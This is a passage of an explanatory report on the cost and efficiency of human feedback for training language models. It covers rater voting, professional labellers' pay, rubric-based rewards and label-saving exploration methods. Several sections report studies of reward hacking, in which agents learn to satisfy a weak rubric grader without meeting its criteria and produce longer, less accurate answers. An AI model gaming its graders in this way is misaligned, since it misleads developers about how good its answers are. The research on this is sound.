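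Jain and colleagues' figures for the 280 difficult sentences show both patterns. The table's predictions assume five raters who make mistakes independently.

| Help given | One rater | Predicted majority | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 83% | 71% |
| Search results and quotations | 75% | 90% | 85% |

Extra votes added almost nothing when raters had no help, which suggests that the same sentences misled most people. With quotations, voting achieved most of the predicted gain. Some of this difference may come from practice, because the raters who had help worked later. The unaided figures for one rater and for the majority also come from separate rounds. But the gap between 71% and 83% is too large to be sampling error, since the margin on 280 sentences is about five percentage points.

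The developer should also look at which mistakes labellers share. Labellers who reject good answers at random slow training, but those who consistently accept wrong answers that sound confident train the model to produce more of them. The developer therefore has to repeat the check on answers from the newly trained model. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment misjudged 31% of the model's programs before it was trained and 46% afterwards, so testing them only on the first model would have greatly overstated their usefulness. If labellers share the same mistakes, the money is better spent on evidence, on more time per question where that lets people check the answer, or on experts.

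## The market for expert time, and rubrics written by professionals

A developer whose labellers can't tell right answers from wrong ones may have to pay for people who can. Several companies now sell professionals' time by the hour, and Mercor is one of the largest. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for software engineers. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business to supply them. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and its competitors include Surge AI and Scale AI. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

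### What an hour costs

Most published pay rates are advertised rates. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's offers to doctors, lawyers and finance experts in September 2026, and a Wall Street Journal article in Mint lists others from early that year. The highest rates appear in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*.

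| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Psychiatry expert | Up to $350 | Al Bayan |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Consultants and investment bankers, at Surge AI | $300–500 | Al Bayan |
| Software engineers | $70–110 | Mercor |
| Video editors | Up to $45 | Mint |

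People with a degree and two or three years' experience in any field can earn $50 to $60 an hour writing research questions and answers, according to Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*.

Mercor has given different figures for its average hourly rate in 2026. In September, its page for experts listed $111, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, spoke of about $125. Al Bayan reported a company figure of about $105, and Mercor's home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90 in November. Part of the spread may be due to the difference between averaging over contracts and averaging over hours worked. Mercor also says that AI trainers in general earn about $31 an hour, a figure it compiled from job websites, but it benefits from the contrast with its own rates.

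Evidence of what people actually earn is scarcer. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, makes as much from 20 hours a week of training AI as from 40 hours at her job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. An Italian lawyer told Fast Company that his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour. Finland's public broadcaster found a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3.

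Total payouts give a rough check on the averages. CzechCrunch's *Jsou tři, je jim teprve 22 a na papíře mají miliardy* reports that in October 2025 Mercor said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day. A year later it claimed over $4 million a day, and press reports still put the number of contractors at about 30,000. Split among that many people, $4 million a day is about $930 each per week, or roughly ten hours' pay at $90 an hour, which is believable for part-time work. But payouts had grown 2.7-fold while the reported number of contractors stayed the same, so either each contractor was earning far more or the 30,000 figure was out of date.

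The developer pays more than the professional receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors' pay makes up 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, the developer pays $129 to $150 for an hour of work that earns the professional $90.

### Work that a computer can't check

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He describes a growing worry in the industry that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Software engineering was an exception because a computer can run a program and test whether it works, so a model can practise by trial and error without a person judging each attempt. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

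No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on tests written by professionals. In Mercor's *Finance Expert is no longer accepting applications*, the work for investment bankers includes building a financial model from company filings and then writing "the rubric a grader uses to mark a model's attempt wrong". Past rates were $100 to $130 an hour. Mercor's *Payer & Market Access Expert* offers $175 to $300 for writing and criticising rubrics about commercial drugs.

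Much professional work still has no public benchmark. The US government's occupational database lists 18,797 job tasks, and Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public benchmarks covered 924 of them, or 5%. Mercor, which sells benchmarks, left out private ones and those that models have already mastered, so existing benchmarks probably cover more than 5% of the tasks.

Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a correct result reached through faulty reasoning, but a rubric can penalise the faulty steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

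### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The usual formula is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights.

Faults have negative weights, and a total score below zero counts as zero. The score is then used as the agent's reward during reinforcement learning, in place of a reward model's score.

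Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. A language model wrote the rubric from that reference answer. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, a short one that recommends the safe dose and gives a reason, and a detailed one that recommends the full 780 without a warning.

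| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Detailed, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says that the blood values call for cautious treatment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
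| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 22 | 9 (41%) | 9 (41%) |

The unsafe answer ties with the safe one because points for easy criteria make up for the missing dose recommendation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how an agent can learn to exploit this. If a careless grader also gives the unsafe answer the three points for the calculation, even though it never adjusts the dose, it scores 55% and the safe answer scores 41%.

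Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. The grader can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the mark.

### Hours spent once, answers graded many times

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it, or nearly ten per conversation.

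If a physician took ten minutes to judge one answer, judging a new model's answers to all 5,000 conversations would take 833 hours and cost $92,500 at $111 an hour. Judging the next model's answers would cost the same again. Once physicians have written a rubric, each further test costs only computing.

This saving is useful only if the grader applies the criteria much as a physician would. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a 0-to-100 measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. HealthBench's developers had found similar agreement between human graders. The models therefore seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though a good deal of disagreement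 remains.

In training, the professional time a rubric saves depends on how many answers a model grades with it. If a professional needs three and a half hours to write a rubric and ten minutes to judge an answer, the rubric saves time once the model has graded more than 21 answers. Gunjal and colleagues had their agent write 16 answers each time it trained on a question, so such a rubric would start saving time in the second round on that question.

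A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can score any number of answers, including answers to questions that no labeller saw, but a detailed rubric applies to only one question. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used the same general criteria for every question, so professionals would have to write a new rubric for each training question. At three and a half hours each and $111 an hour, rubrics for the 3,500 questions in one of the paper's experiments would cost about $1.36 million.

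Language models may be able to do much of this writing. In that experiment, an agent trained with clinicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations. An agent trained with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, a difference too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. The score was 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, and 23.9% when the grader gave only an overall mark, with no rubric. Training an agent to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%. If a good reference answer contains most of what the rubric needs, a developer could pay experts for answers and have a model turn them into criteria.

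The main result was a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with overall marks, but GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. An agent that had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would have benefited from them in the test too. A gain of up to 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers.

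### Answers that meet the criteria without being good

Mahmoud and colleagues, who like Gunjal work at Scale AI, tested how much of such a gain is real. They trained agents on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria for which the agent had newly gained credit but which all three leading models rejected.

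With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The agent was increasingly learning to pass the grader without meeting the criteria. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. On HealthBench, the medical agent trained with the weaker grader later lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving until the end of training.

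In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion required two things, such as the calculation and the adjusted dose above, and the answer contained only one. Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds in similar proportions.

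Training with the stronger grader improved the medical agent's answers by the rubric's criteria but appeared to lower their overall quality. The three leading models compared answers from before and after this training. They preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained agent's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained agent's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness, about one for relevance and almost one for factual correctness.

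Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria caused the drop in quality. Their rubrics gave about 90% of the weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to being correct or leaving something out. An agent can earn points for inclusion by writing more, and the longer answers also contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational, with one training run per setup, and the judges of overall quality were also models. Still, quality dropped in all four main runs.

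Machines had generated those rubrics. HealthBench's clinicians gave more weight to faults and correctness, at 22.5%, but still gave 76.1% to inclusion. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than to foresee how it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the machine-written criteria about pitfalls made no difference to the score, and they suggest that writing good ones requires human intuition and knowledge of the field. Experts might therefore make the best use of their time by describing typical wrong answers and leaving the list of required facts to a model, though neither study tested this.

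Researchers have also proposed repairs that take little or no expert time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the agent to specialise in a few easy criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubrics before training starts. But new faults can appear as the agent changes, and a rubric corrected only at the start may not cover them. Someone may have to keep revising it, much as the labellers of 2017 had to keep answering questions throughout training.

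### The 2017 bill at professional pay

In 2017, five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost $36 at the minimum wage, and computing cost $25. At Mercor's $111 an hour, the same five hours would cost $555. If computing still cost $25, labels would make up 96% of the $580 total. Halving the number of labels would save $278, or 48% of the total, compared with $18, or 30%, in 2017. Including Mercor's share, the five hours would cost the customer about $790 to $925.

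Judging Pong doesn't require a professional, and the questions that do take longer to answer. The 5,000 comparisons in the original estimate took 3.6 seconds each. If each took 419 seconds, the average for comparing two long answers in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, they would take 582 hours and cost about $64,600 at professional pay. The higher pay multiplies the cost by 15, and the longer time per comparison multiplies it by another 116. Avoiding one label saves less than a cent in the original case, 11 cents at professional pay, and about $13 if the label also takes seven minutes.

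Computing would also cost more, since $25 does not pay for training a large language model. Avoiding one label can therefore save over a thousand times as much money as in 2017 without saving a larger share of the total budget.

### What the hourly rate leaves out

The rates cover only the time a company agrees to pay for. Dagens PS reports that applicants complain on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that lead nowhere. But Mercor, in its listing for generalists, promises a short paid assessment after an interview with an AI system.

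Unpaid work continues after hiring. Mercor's contractors install software that tracks their time, and managers may remove people who exceed the limit for a task. A television writer told Dzieza that he switched the tracker off to read instructions, and again when he ran over the limit, so that he would look faster. If a contractor paid $90 an hour spends five hours on a task but records only the three and a half allowed, the contractor receives $315, or $63 an hour, and the records understate the human time by 30%. A developer who uses such records to compare how long two kinds of question take could choose the slower one by mistake.

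The time limits also affect quality. One retail expert had to write requests that current models would fail, and her limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written. Data companies forbid this, but a Mercor spokeswoman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI. A developer who buys such work may be paying a professional's rate for a model's judgement, and a grader based on a similar model may not detect the mistakes in it.

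Projects start and stop with little warning. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya lost her first project two days after starting, when Mercor paused and then cancelled it. A later project required harder work in the same time for $8 less an hour. On another, workers waited for tasks and rushed to claim them before they ran out. Interruptions like these can also raise the developer's costs, because new workers have to learn the instructions and hurried workers make more mistakes.

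Experts also have to work harder as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT then answers them in half an hour. If drafting a problem takes an hour and the model fails half of them, each usable problem takes two hours and costs $222 at $111 an hour. If the model fails only one in twenty, each one takes 20 hours and costs $2,220. Some Mercor teams now act out whole companies to find models' weaknesses. They produce a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts for an imaginary business before another team starts writing the problems and rubrics.

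Checking also becomes more important as models improve, because a model can appear to fail when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of draft problems have wrong reference answers, and the developer keeps only the problems the model fails. If the model fails half of the sound problems, about 4% of those kept will be faulty. If it fails only 5% of the sound ones, the faulty share rises to 29%, even though the experts make no more mistakes than before.

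## A tenfold saving in labels, measured on a simulated labeller

A single human judgement can cost several dollars, so needing a tenth as many would save a lot of money. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a method that used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. It projects that the saving would eventually grow to a thousandfold. However, a larger language model made all the comparisons in place of human labellers, so the experiment could count them but could not measure human time.

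### Four ways to collect the same comparisons

The researchers compared four methods, all starting from the same version of Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. This version had been trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons. Each method used up to 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

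| Method | Which model writes the answers | When the models learn | Which two answers the labeller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Once, after all the choices are in | A random pair |
| Periodic | A new model after every 25,600 choices | At each change of model, from scratch, on all choices so far | A random pair |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 choices | A random pair out of sixteen answers |
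| Information-directed | The current model | After every 64 choices | The pair out of sixteen answers that should teach the most |

In offline RLHF, the reward model never learns from the better answers that appear later in training, a weakness Christiano and colleagues noticed in 2017. Periodic RLHF reduces this problem, more so with shorter periods, but it requires training new models from scratch each period. The online method instead makes small adjustments to the existing models.

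The information-directed method works as follows:

1. The current model writes sixteen answers to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, 100 separate reward estimates each predict how likely the labeller is to prefer one answer to the other.
3. The software sends the labeller the pair for which these 100 predictions vary the most.
4. After 64 prompts, the software adjusts the main reward model and the 100 estimates to fit the new choices.
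5. The language model trains on the reward model's predictions for those 64 prompts, and for another 64 without any new choices from the labeller. It then writes answers for the next batch.

The 100 estimates share almost all of one large network, so they add less than 5% to its size. Each has a small network that learns from the choices and another that keeps its random starting values. The random values make the estimates differ on pairs that the choices so far give little information about.

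Suppose all 100 estimates give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred to answer B. The variance of the predictions is zero, so the software will not request a label for this pair. For another pair, half the estimates predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the labeller's choice will be strong evidence against half of the estimates. The 2017 experiments also selected pairs by disagreement, among three models, with little benefit.

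In the fifth step, the language model receives a training signal for each answer in a pair, equal to the answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With these signals, online training improved the model for a while and then ruined it. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive nudge to every signal; a nudge of 0.01, for example, would make these two signals +0.21 and −0.19. They don't explain why this works. One plausible reason is that pushing down the probability of a weak answer can make even worse text more likely, and the nudge keeps the model closer to the kind of answer it already writes. Slower learning also delayed the collapse but gave worse results.

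### What the tenfold figure compares

The researchers measured each model by its win rate, the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the simulated labeller would prefer its answer to the starting model's. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

At one minute per comparison and $20 an hour, the 180,000 comparisons saved would have taken 3,000 hours and cost $60,000. But the method has to generate sixteen answers per prompt instead of two, so some of the money saved is spent on extra computing.

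The tenfold gain comes from the whole method, which combines frequent updates with choosing which questions to ask. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* points out that the periodic and plain online methods also improved on offline RLHF, although neither matched the full method. A developer that already collects fresh comparisons between rounds of training, as Anthropic did roughly weekly in its 2022 project, should therefore expect switching to reduce the labels it needs by less than 90%.

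According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier research on choosing questions for language models had reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. One forerunner, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), also used estimates of uncertainty to reach high performance with far fewer questions, but it trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

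Other teams will find the 2026 result hard to check because the paper deliberately omits some details needed to reproduce it. The paper also covers only one size of language model.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project the gain at larger numbers of labels, the researchers fitted a curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b differ between methods. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%, so the model is as good as its starting point. The exponent b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink as n grows.

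Let n₁ be the number of choices that the new method uses, and n₂ the number that offline RLHF needs for the same win rate. The two win rates are equal when (n₁/a₁)^b₁ = (n₂/a₂)^b₂. Solving for n₂ and dividing by n₁ gives

gain = n₂/n₁ = constant × n₁^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the power of n₁ is zero and the gain stays the same however many labels the developer buys. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing.

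Suppose b is 0.22 for the new method and 0.10 for offline RLHF. Halving losses then takes 23 times as many labels with the new method and 1,024 times as many with offline RLHF. A tenfold saving in labels before this improvement becomes a saving of about 440-fold after it.

The paper does not give the fitted values of a and b, but the ratio of the exponents follows from its two headline gains. Between 20,000 and a million choices, n₁ grows 50-fold and the gain grows 100-fold. Since 50 to the power of 1.18 is 100, the ratio is about 2.2. The two middle rows of this table are calculated from that ratio and are not in the paper.

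| Choices, new method | Equivalent choices, offline | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 | Both measured |
| 100,000 | 6.6 million | 66 | Offline extrapolated |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 | Offline extrapolated |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 | Both extrapolated |

The offline experiment ended at 200,000 choices, so any gain much above ten depends on the offline curve continuing in the same way. For the thousandfold figure, the curve must hold up to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone tested. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. If the ratio of the exponents were 1.8 instead of 2.2, the gain at a million choices would be about 230, and if it were 1.5, the gain would be about 70.

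The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. Offline RLHF might level off earlier, since all its comparisons involve answers from the weak starting model. In that case no number of offline labels would match the new method, and the gain would be meaningless. The new method might level off too, once a nine-billion-parameter model can't learn any more of the labeller's preferences.

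Nobody would buy a billion comparisons in any case, since they would take almost 17 million hours at a minute each. A developer would care more about how much the model improves between 200,000 and a million choices. With the invented exponent of 0.22, those 800,000 extra choices would reduce the model's losses by 30%.

### A labeller that also scored the results

The simulated labeller was a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers and picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it was inconsistent when the scores were close, as people are with close answers. Asghari and colleagues wanted its preferences to be more complex than those of the models they trained because they hoped their results would carry over to people.

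The same reward model also computed the win rates. If it preferred confident wrong answers, as Anthropic's reward model sometimes did, the most efficient method would learn that preference fastest and score best for it. A test with known right answers, or with human judges, would reveal such a problem. The paper shows a mathematics question that the information-directed model answers correctly and the offline model gets wrong, but this is a chosen example rather than a measurement.

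The experiment also suited the learning method because the simulated labeller exactly followed the Bradley-Terry formula for choices, which the reward models assumed. Human labellers depart from the formula in ways that are not purely random. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses crowd labels for simulated robots, describes two sources of conflict: different people judge the same movement by different criteria, and one person may judge the same pair differently on another day. A labeller who values speed and one who values smoothness will repeatedly disagree on the same kind of pair. A simulator with a single hidden score can't reproduce this, even if the researchers flip some of its answers at random.

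Earlier comparisons with real people don't suggest a fixed correction for converting simulated label counts into human ones. On Atari, people often had to give more labels than a perfect program to get the same result. But for the writing styles in OpenAI's 2019 project, training took far fewer human labels than a test with a program had suggested.

### Whether people would find the chosen pairs harder

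A saving in labels becomes a smaller saving in time if the chosen pairs take people longer or lead to more mistakes. Suppose they take twice as long as random pairs, and people's error rate rises from 10% to 25%. The developer then needs about 2.8 times as many answers for the same information, and the method cuts the hours by a factor of only about 1.8, rather than ten. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones for this method.

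*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes how a badly designed rule can choose questions for a robot to ask that people can't answer. The rule considered only how unsure the robot was about the person's answer. It often produced two movements that looked so similar that the robot couldn't predict the answer and the person couldn't give a useful one.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

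information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty of a person whose preferences are known.

For the pair on which all 100 estimates predicted 50%, the answer is uncertain by one bit and would remain so even if the labeller's preferences were known, so the gain is zero. For the pair on which the estimates were split between 10% and 90%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Google DeepMind's variance rule ranks these two pairs in the same order, so it should avoid most pairs that are a toss-up for everyone.

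Its examples partly support this. For a prompt to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral", which a person can tell apart at a glance.

In a second example, about a 1933 order on gold ownership, the two low-variance answers were nearly identical sentences, about 60 words in total. The two high-variance answers gave the same main reason but supported it differently, in about 250 words total. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take a minute instead of 15 seconds, and the labeller would also have to check the supporting claims against the article. These pairs are extremes, and a random pair would probably fall between them. Still, longer answers contain more points on which they can differ, so a rule that selects for disagreement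 may tend to choose them.

Choosing questions may also add little once training is online. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit over random choice in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper suggests that modern models already encode a good deal about what people prefer, and that fresh answers from the current model are varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

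The two results don't directly contradict each other. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested one selection strategy, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered pairs by the gap between their rewards. That strategy had no counterpart to the 100 estimates. Asghari and colleagues also found that methods without a reward model did much worse than their online method. But a developer can't assume that every method of choosing questions will save labels.

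### Simulated labellers with human faults

Simulated labellers let researchers repeat an experiment many times. With 2,000 questions per run, ten runs and six kinds of labeller, testing one method on one task takes 120,000 answers. People would need 100 hours to give that many, even at three seconds per answer.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, used this advantage to study human error. They built a benchmark of four simulated robot tasks, including walking on four legs and pressing a button, and six labellers who judged pairs of clips. One labeller was perfect, and each of the others had a single fault or habit:

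- A random labeller followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often misjudged close pairs.
- A careless labeller gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, even on easy pairs.
- A short-sighted labeller gave each moment 10% less weight than the moment after it. Something that happened ten steps before the end of a clip counted only 35% as much as the last step.
- One labeller skipped pairs in which neither clip was good enough.
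- One labeller declared a tie when the clips were about equally good.

Wrong answers harmed learning the most. Both methods tested were fairly efficient with correct labels but often did poorly with the random and careless labellers. But on the four-legged robot, the agent learned better from the labellers that skipped questions or declared ties than from the perfect one, which always had to choose. This suggests that an interface should let people say that two behaviours are equal or not worth comparing, as the 2017 contractors could.

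Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions for the four-legged robot task. Picking pairs about which the reward model was uncertain worked better than picking at random, although it led to more ties. Picking pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible did not help and slowed down the software. On most tasks, it made little difference whether more questions came early, more came late, or the number stayed the same throughout.

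These simulated labellers had only one fault at a time, while a tired person may be both careless and short-sighted. None took longer over a hard question. The results also can't reflect faults that researchers didn't think of, such as a liking for answers that sound authoritative. Simulations like these can show that a method fails when 10% of labels are wrong, but they can't show how often people will mislabel the pairs it selects.

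Checking a simulator against people requires training the same methods with both. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for language-model training, did this for some of its methods and compared the resulting rankings. Its simulated labellers were cheap and agreed closely with the majority of three human labellers. The human labellers were the 16 of 34 candidates who had agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Even a simulator that ranks methods correctly may give the wrong size for the differences between them. If people replaced Gemini in the 2026 experiment, the information-directed method could still be the best but save only half the labels instead of nine tenths.

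### Whether RLHF gains from more data

Asghari and colleagues contrast their results with *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they describe too broadly as finding only insignificant gains from much more preference data. Hou, Du and colleagues did find that a model's scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly and then levelled off as it trained on more than 200,000 prompts. But an existing reward model scored the model's answers to those prompts, so this training needed no new human labels.

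Hou and colleagues found that the reward model kept improving as they gave it more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled right or wrong, and tested how well the reward model picked the best of several new solutions. For data sets of the same size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions to each question. If this also holds for human preferences, a developer should spread a labelling budget over many prompts.

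*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an even less favourable result for practice prompts, in which raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the model worse, possibly because good prompts are scarce. This result also concerns the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that human comparisons lose their value.

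A finding by Hou and colleagues is more relevant to the 2026 projection. In their experiment, the reward kept rising after the test scores had stopped. A win rate computed by a reward model could likewise rise without the answers becoming more correct. The Gemini labeller was separate from the reward model that trained Gemma, so it could detect some of that model's mistakes, but not those it shared.

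Hou and colleagues also found that larger language models gained less from RLHF. With the same reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a model with nine billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The information-directed method might save as large a share of labels on a bigger model, but the labels could improve that model less.

### Pairing answers as in a chess tournament

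A developer may also want a good ranking of a fixed set of answers from a small number of comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed a method from chess. In a Swiss tournament, each round matches players with similar scores, so strong players soon stop meeting weak ones. Their variant, Swiss InfoGain, gives each possible pair the value

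p × (1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. The value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance.

The test used 100 imaginary items with hidden scores and a program that compared them. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, a saving of about 86%. However, the paper is inconsistent about the number of comparisons, because it reports roughly 550 for the method in another experiment.

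Although these budgets are small in total, they allow many comparisons per item. With 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears 50 times, whereas a language-model developer may show a labeller each answer only once. The method also estimates a separate score for each item and can't score new ones, so a developer would still have to train a reward model on the results.

Comparing evenly matched items may also be a poor use of human time. The formula gives the highest value to any pair in which each item has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, whether the software lacks information or the items really are equally good. The simulated labeller often called a tie when two items were close, but it took no longer on these pairs than on others. People would also have to wait between rounds while the software chose the next pairs, unless they had other work to do.

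### What theory guarantees

Mathematicians have proved limits on how many comparisons certain learning methods need. They usually measure regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour over all rounds of comparison.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the regret of one such method grows no faster than about the square root of the number of comparisons. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks. Ignoring slowly growing terms, it is at most proportional to

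√(κ × d³ / T),

where T is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features that determine the reward. To halve the guaranteed shortfall, the developer needs four times as many comparisons, and to cut it to a tenth, 100 times as many. Doubling the number of features multiplies the required comparisons by eight.

The factor κ reflects how lopsided comparisons can become. It is about 5 if the largest possible gap in reward is 1, and about 150 if it is 5. When one behaviour is almost certain to win, the labeller's answer adds little information, so the guarantee allows for many more questions.

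A second version of the method collects questions in batches, so several people can answer at once, and chooses questions that cover the least-explored features. In experiments, it did about as well as the first version while using far fewer questions.

A badly designed method can waste an enormous number of comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible answers, one good and two equally bad. The method's estimates of how each bad answer compares with the good one are uncertain, so it explores both. But it does so by comparing the bad answers with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

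There is at least a 16% chance that this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the range of possible rewards to the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that ratio is 10, the method could still be performing badly after 11,000 comparisons. Li and Yan propose instead comparing an answer from the latest model with one from the previous model. They prove that the regret then no longer grows exponentially with any of these quantities, although their proof covers only a simplified setting without prompts.

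In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee that depends on the comparisons their method collects. The method favours answers unlike those people have already compared, and on easier tasks its guarantee can be tighter than a worst-case bound. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) proves that, for one family of methods, the human data needed is a small fraction of the data needed to train the agent. This agrees with the 2017 Atari experiments, in which people judged less than 1% of the agent's play.

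These proofs rely on the strong assumption that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and several rely on another, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The results describe how the number of comparisons grows but leave out constants that could be large, so a developer can't use them to tell whether 20,000 comparisons will be enough.

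## Letting an AI label most comparisons and people the rest

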